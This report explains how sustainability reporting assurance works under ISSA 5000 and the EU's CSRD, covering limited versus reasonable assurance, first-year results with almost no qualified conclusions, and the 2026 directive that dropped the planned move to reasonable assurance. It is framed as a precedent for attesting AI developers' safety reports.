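# Mandatory sustainability reporting assurance as a precedent for AI safety attestation

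## What an assurance engagement is and what its two levels mean

Developers of the most capable AI systems now publish reports on the safety of their models, and a growing number of proposals call for an independent party to attest those reports. Sustainability reporting is a recent attempt to make that kind of check compulsory for similarly uncertain information. Its lessons for AI depend first on what such a check involves.

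In an assurance engagement, an independent party gathers evidence on reported information and publishes a conclusion on whether the information meets stated criteria. The yearly audit of a company's financial statements is a familiar example. For sustainability information, such as a company's reported emissions, water use and labour practices, the main international standard is ISSA 5000. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards for auditors, issued it in November 2024. National bodies republish it for their members, as in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). According to the IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, 24 jurisdictions had adopted the standard or a local equivalent by September 2026,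 a few of them only for voluntary engagements.

### Parties, subject matter and criteria

The company prepares the report and stays responsible for it, and also for the internal controls that should keep errors out of it. The assurer, who may be an audit firm or another qualified provider, gathers the evidence and signs the conclusion. The users are the people who rely on the report. ISSA 5000 covers only attestation engagements, in which the company does the measuring and the assurer checks the result. (In a direct engagement, which falls outside the standard, the assurer does the measuring too.)

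Users take no part in the work, but a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions they make based on the report. The possible users of a sustainability report include investors, lenders, employees, regulators and local communities. A lender and a family living downstream of a factory may care about quite different errors. When the readership is that broad, ISSA 5000 allows the assurer to narrow the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests". This is practical, but unless the law specifies whose decisions count, the assurer and the company's management may be the ones who decide.

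The assurer's conclusion is about the information a company reports, not the company's conduct. When a steelworks reports a figure for its carbon dioxide emissions, the assurer concludes on whether the company worked out that figure as the criteria require. A company with very high emissions can therefore receive a clean conclusion, provided that it reports them according to the criteria.

Without criteria the exercise would have no content, because two competent people could look at the same steelworks and arrive at different numbers with neither of them wrong. Before accepting the work, the assurer must therefore evaluate whether the criteria are suitable, and there are five tests:

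- Relevance: the criteria lead to information that helps users decide.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- Reliability: different people who apply them to the same facts get reasonably consistent results.
- Neutrality: they do not tilt the result in a direction that suits someone.
- Understandability: users can follow the information that results.

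A criterion such as "water saved at sites that improved" fails on completeness and neutrality, however accurately a company applies it, because it leaves out every site where water use went up. Under ISSA 5000, the assurer may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or from a recognised body with a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. The assurer may not presume this of criteria the company wrote itself. In both cases, users must have access to the criteria. If the assurer finds the criteria unsuitable and cannot get them changed, it must decline the engagement unless the law requires it to accept. If the assurer discovers the defect after accepting, it can no longer give a clean conclusion and must consider withdrawing.

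### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assurer most needs to avoid giving a clean conclusion on a report that contains a material misstatement. The chance of doing so is called engagement risk, and it has three components. Inherent risk is how prone the information is to error before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls miss the error. Detection risk, the only component the assurer directly influences, is the chance that the assurer's procedures also miss it.

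Auditing textbooks often multiply the three:

engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If the three component risks are 50, 40 and 25 percent, to use invented figures, the engagement risk is 5 percent. If the assurer does less testing and detection risk rises from 25 to 75 percent, the engagement risk rises to 15 percent. ISSA 5000 lists the same components but gives no figures for them. It distinguishes the two levels of assurance by how far the assurer must reduce engagement risk, which in turn determines the procedures.

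| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the assurer accepts | Higher, but low enough for the assurance to be "meaningful" | "Acceptably low", though hardly ever zero |
| Where the assurer looks for possible errors | In each disclosure as a whole | In each separate claim within a disclosure, such as the claim that it covers every site |
| Internal controls | The assurer learns about them mainly by asking | The assurer also examines whether important controls are well designed and in use |
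| Analysis of the figures | The assurer forms an expectation and asks management about surprises | The expectation must be precise enough to expose a material error, and management's answers need further evidence |
| Testing | Fewer tests, smaller samples | More tests of controls and records, larger samples |
| Conclusion | Negative form | Positive form |

Assurers apply the same threshold for a material error at both levels but gather less evidence for limited assurance, according to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. Even at the limited level, an assurer who finds a sign of material misstatement must keep working until it is clear that the report either is misstated or probably is not. A company can also mix the levels, for instance with reasonable assurance on its climate disclosures and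 limited assurance on everything else.

The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) contains sample assurance reports that its staff wrote for an imaginary company. In the reasonable assurance version, the assurer writes, "In our opinion, the accompanying Sustainability Report is fairly presented, in all material respects". In the limited assurance version, the assurer writes that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the sustainability report is not fairly presented.

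A reader learns less from the negative conclusion in a limited assurance report, because it would be true whether the assurer found nothing after a thorough search or a brief one. The positive opinion in a reasonable assurance report can also be wrong, but the assurer must have enough evidence to support the statement itself. Because the value of a negative conclusion depends mostly on what the assurer did, a limited assurance report must include a summary of the work performed, while a reasonable assurance report need not. The limited assurance report must also include a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance would have been.

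Nobody has agreed on a figure for the difference between the two levels. Whether risk is "acceptably low" is a professional judgment that depends on the circumstances of each engagement. The minimum for limited assurance is similarly imprecise, since the work must be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The range between that minimum and reasonable assurance is wide, and ICAEW, writing about the older general standard ISAE 3000, accepts that limited assurance reports can fall anywhere within it. Two companies may therefore publish identically worded conclusions that rest on very different amounts of work.

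It would be hard to define a level of assurance as a percentage, because most engagements combine different kinds of evidence. A practitioner can estimate an error rate, with a margin around it, from a random sample of fuel invoices but not from an interview with a plant manager. Much of the evidence is, in the words of ISSA 5000, "persuasive rather than conclusive". The practitioner can form a judgment from this mix but can't really calculate a probability.

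Standard setters kept two levels of assurance, although part of the profession wanted to avoid the difficulty by having only one. *Principles of Assurance Engagements*, an issues paper from the European accountancy federation FEE, written when sustainability reporting was still an emerging subject for auditors, urged standard setters to reject the split between "high" and "moderate" assurance. It proposed that all engagements aim at reasonable assurance, and that assurers who had to stop short of it explain the particular limitation.

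*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers understand the difference between the two levels. Its participants were 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for non-professional investors. Everyone read the same disclosure about water use at a fictional electronics manufacturer, along with either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, and rated their confidence in the disclosure. The students trusted limited assurance less than reasonable assurance, but they trusted it more than the auditors did (p = 0.04). The experiment detected no difference between the groups at the reasonable level (p = 0.67).

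Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because participants had to answer questions about the assurance level correctly before they could continue. Somebody skimming an annual report would presumably do worse. However, the finding that the gap is larger for limited assurance passes the usual 5 percent threshold only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.042). The benchmark, the auditors' ratings, also reflects what auditors think their work supports rather than how often assured reports turn out to be wrong.

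### Conclusions that are not clean

An assurer must modify the conclusion if necessary evidence is missing or if the evidence shows a material misstatement. If the problem is material but confined to part of the report, the assurer gives a qualified conclusion, which accepts the report "except for" the matter in question. If evidence is missing on too much of the report for an exception to cover, the assurer issues a disclaimer, which means declining to give any conclusion. If misstatements are that widespread, the assurer gives an adverse conclusion, which states that the report does not meet the criteria.

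In a limited assurance engagement, a failure is worded far more firmly than a pass, because the assurer drops the negative form when the conclusion is adverse. In the IAASB's model adverse report for a limited engagement, the assurer states outright that the sustainability report "is not prepared in accordance with" the law.

An emphasis of matter is milder than a modified conclusion. The assurer draws attention to a point that the company has already disclosed and that is fundamental to understanding the report, and adds that the conclusion is not modified. The IAASB's example is a company whose ability to stay in business is in serious doubt. The company has disclosed this properly, so the assurer has no reason to qualify the conclusion, but the doubt could undermine the assumptions behind the company's statements about later years.

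### How sustainability information differs from accounts

Auditors of financial statements have advantages that sustainability assurers mostly lack. Financial accounts use one unit, money, and come from double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction in two places that have to balance, so an error in one place tends to show up in another. A sustainability report mixes tonnes, cubic metres, injury rates and narrative, which don't have to balance against each other. ICAEW points out that one person may calculate a company's carbon footprint using a spreadsheet and some files of supporting notes.

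This particularly weakens limited assurance, which relies largely on asking management questions and comparing figures with expectations. The half-year review of a listed company's accounts is also a limited assurance engagement and uses the same methods. They work tolerably well there because the same auditor has recently done a full audit, knows the controls and knows how the numbers normally move. A new environmental measure may have no track record to compare with and no related figures to test it against. ICAEW concludes that analysis alone may then give the assurer much less comfort.

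Some of the data also comes from outside the company. A manufacturer may need figures from its suppliers, and its assurer usually has no authority over their records. ISSA 5000 acknowledges that an assurer can be properly involved in checking work done at a supplier only in limited circumstances.

More of the content is also inherently uncertain. An estimate approximates a present or past quantity that nobody can measure exactly. The standard example is a company's scope 3 emissions, which arise at its suppliers, its customers and elsewhere along its value chain. These emissions have a true value, but nobody knows it, and companies that use different permitted methods will report figures that are hard to compare. Forward-looking information describes events that have not happened yet, so no true value exists yet for the assurer to compare it with. An example is a transition plan, which sets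 out how a company intends to adapt to a low-carbon economy. In the IAASB's model reports, both examples appear under the heading of inherent limitations, next to a clean conclusion, with a caution that the transition plan rests partly on hypothetical assumptions about events "that are not necessarily expected to occur".

### Assurance by choice

Companies bought sustainability assurance long before most of them were required to, and those with a choice usually bought the lower level, limited assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite US figures from the Governance & Accountability Institute, a consultancy, showing that 66 percent of the S&P 500 companies that published a sustainability report for 2023 had at least part of it assured, up from 57 percent a year earlier. Across the Russell 1000, a broader index of large US companies, fewer than one in ten reporting companies chose reasonable assurance.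 In the European Union, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 made assurance mandatory for many companies, starting with limited assurance.

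## The EU's mandatory limited assurance in its first two years

The CSRD applied first to listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees. In 2025, they had to publish a sustainability statement for the 2024 financial year, with limited assurance. Other large companies and smaller listed ones were due to follow, but amendments in 2026 exempted many of them.

The criteria are the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which consist of general requirements and ten topical standards ranging from climate change to business conduct. They contain 1,211 datapoints, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). On the ten topics, a company discloses only what it judges to be material, so it does not have to report every datapoint.

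### What the assurer concludes on

Kamp-Roelands, in *The CSRD*, a study of Dutch listed companies, quotes the provision that defines the assurer's task. The conclusion has to cover four matters:

- whether the sustainability statement complies with the ESRS
- the process that the company used to decide what to report
- the digital tags, which are machine-readable labels on the disclosures
- the disclosures under the EU Taxonomy, a legal classification of environmentally sustainable activities (most companies state what share of their turnover and spending falls under it)

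CEAOB (2024), the committee of European audit regulators, expected no assurance conclusions in 2025 on the tagging of sustainability statements, because the EU had not adopted any rules for it.

Unusually, the CSRD requires assurers to conclude on the company's process for choosing topics. When Dutch companies bought assurance voluntarily in 2023, their assurers often mentioned this process only in the list of procedures. If the process misses a material topic, even one the ESRS don't list, the statement is incomplete and does not comply with the ESRS, however accurate the rest is. The Irish audit and accounting regulator, IAASA, found that eight of the 17 companies reporting in Ireland had added topics of their own. Kenmare Resources, a mining company, reported on how it stores its mining waste, and the insurer FBD reported on farm safety.

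The EU had no assurance standard of its own. The Commission had until October 2026 to adopt one, and in the meantime assurers worked under national standards, with non-binding guidelines from CEAOB. The guidelines made allowances for the first year. Assurers who were short of time could skip the usual risk assessment and pick out the disclosures where material misstatements were likely to arise. They did not have to test records and controls in detail. For estimates, they had to stay critical of the company's methods but did not have to test the underlying details. For forward-looking information, they had to focus on whether the statement set out the company's actual policies, targets and plans, and consider whether its methods were appropriate. CEAOB did not expect them to guarantee that any plan would work.

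### Who may act as assurer, and where the duty applied

By default, the assurer is the firm that already audits the company's accounts. Each member state can also admit other audit firms, accredited providers that are not audit firms, or both. EY lists six countries, including France, that had both put the CSRD into national law and opened the work to non-audit providers. French companies choose their own assurer, according to *Mission de certification des informations en matière de durabilité* (2024), the guidelines of the French audit regulator, H2A. By the end of 2025, France had approved 3,961 statutory auditors and 19 independent organisations for the work, according to H2A's *Rapport annuel 2025 de la Haute autorité de l'audit*.

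Few companies have chosen an assurance provider other than their financial auditor. Of the 196 companies that EY examined for the 2025 financial year, one French company used a non-audit provider, and all the others that bought assurance used their financial auditor. In Ireland, 15 of the 17 companies used their financial auditor, and for nine of them the same person signed both the audit report and the assurance report.

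An EU directive binds companies only once their member state has written it into national law, and member states were slow to do this. By the end of 2025, 22 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had done so, but Germany, Spain and the Netherlands had not. As a result, only about half of the companies in EY's sample were legally required to report under the ESRS, and the others reported voluntarily.

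Voluntary uptake varied a lot. Nearly all large Dutch listed companies behaved as if the law were in force. In Luxembourg, the financial regulator's review, CSSF's *CSRD* (2025), found that almost 60 percent of issuers applied the full ESRS for 2024, and that 63 percent of those had limited assurance. Fewer than two in five issuers therefore applied the full ESRS and had limited assurance.

A company can also withdraw from a voluntary regime. EFRAG's *State of Play 2026* (2026), a review by the body that drafts the ESRS, covered 905 assured statements for 2025, up from 656 the year before. Only 554 companies appeared in both years, partly because some companies in countries without a national law had stopped publishing assured statements. This affects how to interpret the clean conclusions discussed below, because companies in those countries could go without assurance if they expected a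 bad conclusion.

### Testing a double materiality assessment

A double materiality assessment is the company's own judgment of which topics matter, either for its finances or for its effects on people and the environment. The company typically lists its impacts, risks and opportunities, scores each one, and includes in its statement those that score above a threshold it sets. EFRAG analysed the statements with a generative AI tool and checked the results manually. It found that, on average, companies disclosed 30 impacts, risks and opportunities and treated 6.4 of the ten topics as material.

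The assurer has no correct answer to compare a bank's assessment of its material topics with. Among the Irish statements, Barclays Bank reported on six topics, including biodiversity and affected communities, but not on business conduct. Citibank Europe reported on only three, including business conduct. Both received clean conclusions. The banks' businesses may differ enough for both assessments to be right, but their assurers had to judge that without any external measure.

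CEAOB's guidelines describe the work in stages. The assurer first finds out how the company carried out the assessment, and then checks that the published description matches what the company did. Next comes the question whether the process meets the ESRS, meaning that it can pick out the information users need. Finally, the assurer considers the outcome. If something suggests that a material topic is missing, the assurer has to reflect this in the conclusion. (French assurers also check whether the company consulted its works council.)

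Suppose a brewer scores its water use just below its threshold and leaves water out of the statement. An assurer who checked only the process would confirm that the brewer had a scoring method, applied it and described it truthfully. To test the outcome, the assurer might look up which breweries are in dry regions, see whether rival brewers report on water, and ask what local residents have complained about. It would also help to work out how small a change in the scores would put water over the threshold. If a very small change would be enough, the brewer needs a good reason for the scores it chose.

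The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, questioned the six audit firms licensed to audit listed companies, banks and insurers in the Netherlands, and looked at ten of their engagements. According to its report, *CSRD assurance* (2026), most teams challenged management on the outcome of the materiality assessment as well as the process, especially on topics near the threshold. They used scenario analyses, comparisons with similar companies and tests against stakeholders' expectations. One team wrote down which topics it expected to be material before seeing the company's assessment, so that the company's answer would not anchor its own.

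Comparison with similar companies is probably the weakest of these techniques. If a whole industry leaves out an awkward topic, each company's assessment looks normal next to the others. Companies and assurers at a practice forum in Brussels in April 2026 said that benchmarking can't replace a judgment about the particular company.

Kamp-Roelands found that some Dutch assurers stated in their published conclusions only that the assessment matched the company's own description of it. This is much less than the CSRD requires, because a company with a poor process could pass by describing it honestly.

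### Clean conclusions almost everywhere

In March 2025, when the first statements were coming out, KPMG's *Understanding Modified Assurance Conclusions* (2025) forecast that modified conclusions would become more common at first, because companies would struggle to get data from their suppliers and to support their estimates. The forecast was sensible, but it has been wrong for the companies counted so far.

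The counts come from different samples. *ESRS sustainability statements*, a short set of slides from Accountancy Europe (formerly the federation FEE), covers early reports from large EU companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index. IAASA covered every company that had to publish a statement in Ireland. Kamp-Roelands read the assurance reports of all 75 companies in the three main Dutch share indices for the year before the CSRD and the year after. EY returned to the companies it had studied a year earlier.

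| Count | Financial year | Assurance reports | Qualified conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy Europe, reports published by 31 March 2025 | 2024 | 52 | 0 |
| IAASA, Ireland | 2024 | 17 | 0 |
| Kamp-Roelands, Dutch listed companies | 2024 | 63 | 0 |
| EY, reports published by 31 March 2026 | 2025 | 193 | 1 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. Two of the samples stop at the end of March, which leaves out companies that publish late, and a company in a dispute with its assurer is likely to be late. EY and the members of Accountancy Europe's constituent bodies do this kind of work themselves, so they have an interest in how it looks. The Irish and Dutch counts don't depend on an early cut-off, and they support the same conclusion.

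In the Netherlands, qualified conclusions disappeared when the CSRD arrived. Of the 45 assurance reports for 2023, two were qualified, both by KPMG. One was for DSM-Firmenich, where a merger had made it hard to reconcile spending data with the accounts, and therefore hard to tell whether the scope 3 emissions were complete. The other concerned the insurer ASR's insurance-related emissions. For 2024, none of the 63 reports was qualified, even though 18 of the companies were new to assurance and most reports covered far more information than before. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a change. If two qualified reports were distributed at random among the 108 from both years, both would be in 2023 about 17 percent of the time.

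Qualified conclusions did occur elsewhere. Accountancy Europe lists reasons from reports outside its sample, though it doesn't say how many reports there were:

- errors, omissions or inconsistencies in climate disclosures, particularly scope 3 emissions
- missing figures or insufficient data on the materials that a company uses
- reliance on data from third parties that nobody had verified
- incomplete Taxonomy disclosures

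None of the reasons for qualification concerns the double materiality assessment, the part of the statement that depends most on judgment. An assurer can point to a missing figure fairly easily, but management can contest the claim that it should have considered a topic material.

#### Emphasis of matter paragraphs

Assurers added paragraphs to their reports instead of qualifying their conclusions. Half of the 52 reports in Accountancy Europe's sample had an emphasis of matter or a similar paragraph on another matter. In the Dutch study, the share of reports with an emphasis of matter rose from 4 percent for 2023 to 94 percent for 2024. Of the 59 Dutch paragraphs, 54 used highly standardised wording about the double materiality assessment, the inherent limits of the data, or both. The other five dealt with something particular to the company.

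Readers learn little about a particular company when nearly every report has an emphasis of matter paragraph and nearly all of these paragraphs are about the same thing. Kamp-Roelands suggests that assurers may have asked companies to describe their uncertainties so that the assurance report could refer to the description. This is legitimate if the ESRS allow that kind of uncertainty. But CEAOB's guidelines are explicit that an emphasis of matter can't replace a qualified conclusion, and nobody has settled how large an uncertainty can be before the assurer has to qualify the conclusion.

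Dutch assurers became more cautious in other ways too. Eight of the 45 reports for 2023 gave reasonable assurance on at least part of the information, but only four of the 63 for 2024 did. The Commission had suggested that assurers conclude on whether the statement was "fairly presented", which requires judging the overall picture. None of the Dutch assurers used that wording. Most concluded that the statement was prepared in accordance with the ESRS, and Kamp-Roelands suspects they did so partly for fear of litigation.

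#### Fees

Accountancy Europe estimated that companies paid on average 19 percent as much for sustainability assurance as for the audit of their accounts. The figure ranged from 2 to 76 percent. Eleven of the 52 companies paid less than 10 percent and seven paid more than 30.

The ratio is a crude measure of effort, because a company with complicated accounts pays a large audit fee and so has a low ratio even if the sustainability work was thorough. But differences in accounts are unlikely to explain the whole 38-fold range. Some of it probably reflects differences in how much work assurers did for nominally the same level of assurance, although the slides don't include the hours worked, which could confirm this.

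### The second year

Assurers and companies had an easier time in 2026. The best source on their experience is Accountancy Europe's *CSRD Practice Forum Meeting* (2026), a summary of the April forum in Brussels that also describes a survey of assurance teams in six audit networks. The forum was by invitation, the speakers are anonymous and the summary gives no percentages from the survey, so it can show which problems came up but not how common they were.

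The assurance teams found that companies were better prepared and had better data. Forward-looking disclosures, qualitative disclosures and scope 3 emissions remained hard to assure. Estimates and statements about the future took up a large share of the work, as complicated estimates do in a financial audit. Assurers examined management's assumptions, the methods behind the figures and any supporting evidence.

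Some companies at the forum said that limited assurance felt close to reasonable assurance because assurers asked for so much documentation. They wanted to know how much work was "enough". The assurance teams that the AFM interviewed said they had also struggled in the first year to decide how far to go for limited assurance, but they had difficulty describing the problem in concrete terms. Practice also differed by region, and some companies in northern countries reported smoother dealings with their assurers than companies in central and southern Europe.

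Most companies carried their first-year judgments forward. EFRAG found that 82 percent described some update to their double materiality assessment, but the updates ranged from small corrections to a complete rerun after a merger. Among companies in both of EFRAG's samples, the average number of material topics rose only from 6.3 to 6.6.

Several companies at the forum had received little or no feedback from investors, and IAASA noted the same about the first year in Ireland. Assurers therefore have to guess which errors would matter to users' decisions. Some may then demand evidence for datapoints that nobody reads, a practice several companies complained about.

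### Errors fixed early, or an easy test

Assurers may have given so many clean conclusions because companies corrected their errors before publication, or because limited assurance is so easy to pass that assurers never came across the errors that remained. Large companies' financial statements also nearly always get clean audit opinions, and auditors often get companies to correct errors during the audit.

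The AFM saw cases in which assurers got companies to improve their double materiality assessments, add missing greenhouse gas emissions and apply the ESRS properly. Companies had time to make such corrections because some Dutch assurance teams began to look at the materiality process in 2023, more than a year before the statements were due, and teams often reviewed first drafts in the second half of 2024. The AFM doesn't report how many corrections there were or how large they were. Companies' complaints about documentation also suggest that assurers weren't approving statements without scrutiny, although requesting many documents doesn't prove that anyone would find an error in them.

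The rules are one reason to think the test was easy. CEAOB's guidelines left detailed testing optional and relaxed the risk assessment in a year when most of the systems were new. Dutch teams often did more than this, relying heavily on sampling and recalculation, but their practice was uneven. Some teams checked emission factors, which convert fuel or spending into tonnes of carbon dioxide, only against the source the company had used, so they would miss an error caused by a badly chosen source. Others also asked whether the source was reasonable compared with the alternatives.

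The Irish regulator IAASA inspected seven limited assurance engagements and had no significant concerns about the procedures or evidence in the areas it reviewed. This suggests that Irish assurers did what limited assurance requires, but it is weaker evidence that those requirements are enough to catch material errors. Readers of a negative conclusion also depend on the assurer's summary of the work done, and IAASA found that three of the seven firms had not expanded on the procedures in their professional body's template when writing it.

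The Dutch and French reviews can't settle the matter. The AFM did not assess whether assurers had enough evidence or reached the right conclusions. In France, H2A interviewed ten firms about 16 of the 405 engagements that firms had declared, mainly to learn about difficulties, resources and fees. It scheduled the findings for September 2026.

ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, studied first-year statements in 2025. According to Accountancy Europe's summary, it found companies' efforts encouraging but wanted less boilerplate, more judgment specific to each company and clearer materiality disclosures. ESMA then kept materiality among its enforcement priorities because, according to EY's guidance for companies, there was clear room for improvement. These findings show that a company can receive a clean assurance conclusion even if it gives a fairly weak explanation of why it chose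 its topics. They don't show that the clean conclusions were wrong, because a vague disclosure isn't necessarily a material misstatement.

On this evidence, assurers clearly did get some errors corrected, and nobody knows how many were left. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- **Records of corrections.** Assurers have to consider the misstatements they identify, and regulators can inspect their files. A regulator could count the material errors that companies corrected between the first draft and publication. A large number would support the first explanation.
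- **Repeat engagements.** A second team could redo a random sample of clean engagements at the level of reasonable assurance. This would be expensive, but it comes closest to measuring the errors that limited assurance leaves behind.
- **Restated figures.** Second-year statements show the previous year's figures again. If companies often have to correct them for errors, the first assurers missed something. Researchers would need to separate these corrections from changes of method. They would also have to work out what the second-year assurance covered, since 149 of the 193 assurance reports in EY's sample don't address comparative figures explicitly.
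- **Mixed engagements.** About 9 percent of the companies in EY's sample bought reasonable assurance on selected figures. Researchers could compare later corrections to those figures with corrections to the rest, but companies probably choose their best-measured figures for the higher level, which would exaggerate its benefit.

The double materiality assessment needs a separate test because there is no single correct list of material topics. Two teams could independently assess the same company and compare their lists with each other and with the company's. If competent teams often disagreed about which topics to include, a clean conclusion on the assessment could mean little more than that the company's choice was defensible.

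## How the EU dropped its planned move to reasonable assurance

When the EU adopted the CSRD in 2022, it planned limited assurance as the first of two steps. The Commission had to adopt limited assurance standards by 1 October 2026 and reasonable assurance standards by 1 October 2028. Before adopting the second set, it had to assess whether reasonable assurance was feasible for auditors and companies. If it was, the Commission would adopt the standards and set the date from which companies had to obtain reasonable assurance.

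The legislators gave their reasons in the CSRD's recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They wanted sustainability reports eventually to have a similar level of assurance to financial statements. But there was no agreed standard for assuring sustainability reports, and they worried that people would expect different things from a reasonable assurance engagement, especially on qualitative and forward-looking disclosures. Starting at a lower level would give assurers and companies time to learn, and would phase in the cost, which the legislators already knew would be higher for reasonable assurance.

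In February 2026, more than two and a half years before the second deadline, the EU removed the second step.

### From the Omnibus proposal to the directive

Work on the limited assurance standard had begun in March 2024, when the European Commission (2024) asked CEAOB, the committee of audit regulators, for advice on adapting ISSA 5000 to EU law. The European confederation of internal auditors' institutes (ECIIA, 2024) reported that the advice was due before May 2025, but by then the Commission's priorities had changed.

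On 26 February 2025, the European Commission proposed a package called Omnibus I. It was part of a wider programme to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 percent, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained* (2026). The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) opens by citing a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who had drawn attention to the cost of complying with the CSRD.

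The "stop-the-clock" part of the package became law within two months. It gave the large companies that were due to publish their first reports in 2026 another two years. The planned move to reasonable assurance stayed in the law, but the delay would have left the Commission with less evidence for its feasibility assessment, because these companies would have been through one reporting season by October 2028 instead of three.

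The other part changed the substance of the CSRD. The Commission wanted to limit the duty to large companies with more than 1,000 employees and remove the possibility of moving to reasonable assurance, as the CSSF, Luxembourg's regulator, explains in *Omnibus package*. It also wanted to drop the 2026 deadline for the limited assurance standard while keeping an open-ended power to adopt one, according to Accountancy Europe's *Letter to CEAOB on sustainability assurance guidelines and standards* (2025). Companies might then have had to buy assurance for years without a common EU standard for it.

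The European Parliament (2025) restored a deadline of 1 July 2027 but agreed to drop the reasonable assurance standards. Accountancy Europe reported that Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 382 votes to 249, with 13 abstentions. Members voted on the whole package, so we can infer little about their views on assurance. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in December. The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), dated 24 February 2026.

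| | CSRD before the changes | Commission proposal, February 2025 | Directive (EU) 2026/470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Companies that meet two of three tests (over 250 employees, over €50 million turnover, over €25 million balance sheet), and smaller listed companies | Large companies with more than 1,000 employees | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million turnover |
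| Limited assurance standard | By 1 October 2026 | Optional, no deadline | By 1 July 2027 |
| Reasonable assurance standard | By 1 October 2028, if feasible | Removed | Removed |

The new thresholds apply from the 2027 financial year, and a company must exceed both to stay in scope. Some companies that had already published assured statements will drop out, and member states may exempt them for 2025 and 2026 as well. The Commission expected its proposal to remove about 80 percent of companies from the CSRD's scope. The final share should be higher, because the directive kept the proposed employee threshold and raised the turnover threshold.

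### The reasons in the recitals

The legislators explain in a single sentence, in recital 5, that they removed reasonable assurance "to avoid an increase in the costs of assurance for undertakings". They don't estimate the increase or discuss what the higher level of assurance might have been worth to the people who use the reports.

The reason is also weaker than it looks, because under the original law companies would have had to pay for reasonable assurance only if the Commission had first found it feasible for them. And in recital 7, the legislators justify the new thresholds partly by saying that the largest companies are "the most able to absorb the costs" of reporting. After the cut in scope, only those companies could have been required to get reasonable assurance.

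In Recital 4, the legislators accepted that the lack of a common standard for limited assurance had contributed to the problems companies reported with their assurers' work. They still gave the Commission nine more months to write one, so that it would have enough time.

In Recital 18, the legislators also cite a risk that assurers "inadvertently encourage" companies to report unnecessary information or to spend too much on their materiality assessments. This is plausible because an assurer may have signed a wrong conclusion if it lets a company leave out a topic that later proves important, but it risks very little by persuading the company to add an unimportant topic, and can charge for checking it.

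The Commission responded when it revised the ESRS in July 2026. EFRAG, which drafts the standards, had proposed that a company "is not required to" report information that is not material. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) changed this to "shall not", with a few exceptions. Mondaq's *European Commission launches consultation on final drafts of the revised ESRS* interprets the change as a deliberate attempt to restrain assurers. Under the new wording, an assurer can object to a report for including too much as well as too little. But a company that wants to avoid an awkward topic can now say that including it would break the rules, and the assurer then has to argue that the topic is material.

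Another change limits the evidence behind supplier figures. A supplier with 1,000 employees or fewer can refuse to provide information beyond what a voluntary reporting standard contains, and the reporting company may use an estimate instead. Assurers must respect that right when they form their conclusions, so they can challenge a poor estimate but can't treat the supplier's refusal as a failure by the company.

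### Trade secrets and other omissions

In recital 14, the legislators set out when a company may leave out information that it would otherwise have to report. There are four grounds:

- Publication would seriously prejudice the company's commercial position.
- The information is a trade secret.
- The information is classified.
- Other laws protect the information, or publishing it would harm someone's privacy or security. The legislators had defence companies particularly in mind.

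The ESRS already allowed companies to withhold classified information and valuable know-how if they disclosed everything else and the omission did not impair the disclosure's overall relevance. Allowing them to withhold information because of commercial prejudice goes further, so the legislators attached conditions meant to keep such cases exceptional and to protect users. A company can't claim prejudice merely because competitors outside the EU don't have to report the same thing.

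All these omissions are "subject to assurance". The recital does not explain what the assurer has to do, and the four grounds call for different kinds of evidence. Suppose a chemicals company leaves out a pollution figure because a rival could use it to work out a secret process. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that is valuable because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The assurer can test the company's claim against present facts by checking its patents, access records and confidentiality agreements.

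Claims of commercial prejudice are harder to check, because they depend on what competitors or customers would do with the information. Claims that information is classified could be harder still, because an assurer without the necessary clearance may be able to confirm the classification but not whether the company has withheld more than it needed to.

Readers can check some of what a company publishes against other sources, such as permits, satellite images or accounts from local residents, but they can rarely check what it omits. The assurer may be the only outsider who sees what is missing, so the quality of its work matters more for omissions than for almost anything else in the report. Yet the directive that widened the grounds for omission also fixed the level of assurance at limited rather than the higher level, reasonable.

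### The case for and against the higher level

Opponents were right that reasonable assurance would cost companies more, since the extra testing would have added to the fees they were already paying for limited assurance. Opponents also argued that a move in 2028 looked too early, because limited assurance was already proving difficult for companies and assurers. Even a distant deadline can impose costs, because a company that expects stricter checks may start to rebuild its data systems years ahead.

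Reasonable assurance would have been difficult for some of the reported content. An assurer can recalculate emissions from fuel use to a high standard, but it is much less clear what a positive conclusion would require for a materiality assessment, which has no single correct answer.

There were also good reasons to keep the step-up. More thorough work would have helped show how many errors remained in reports that received clean conclusions in the first two years. The expense would also have fallen on fewer companies, and their reports would have been shorter. EFRAG proposed cutting the mandatory datapoints by 61 percent, and estimated that this and its other simplifications would save companies an average of 34 percent of their reporting costs over five years. Companies could have spent part of that saving on better checks of the remaining disclosures.

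Instead of entirely dropping the move to reasonable assurance planned for 2028, the legislators could have postponed the decision, as they did with the limited assurance standard. They could also have required reasonable assurance only for a few well-measured figures, as some companies choose to obtain voluntarily.

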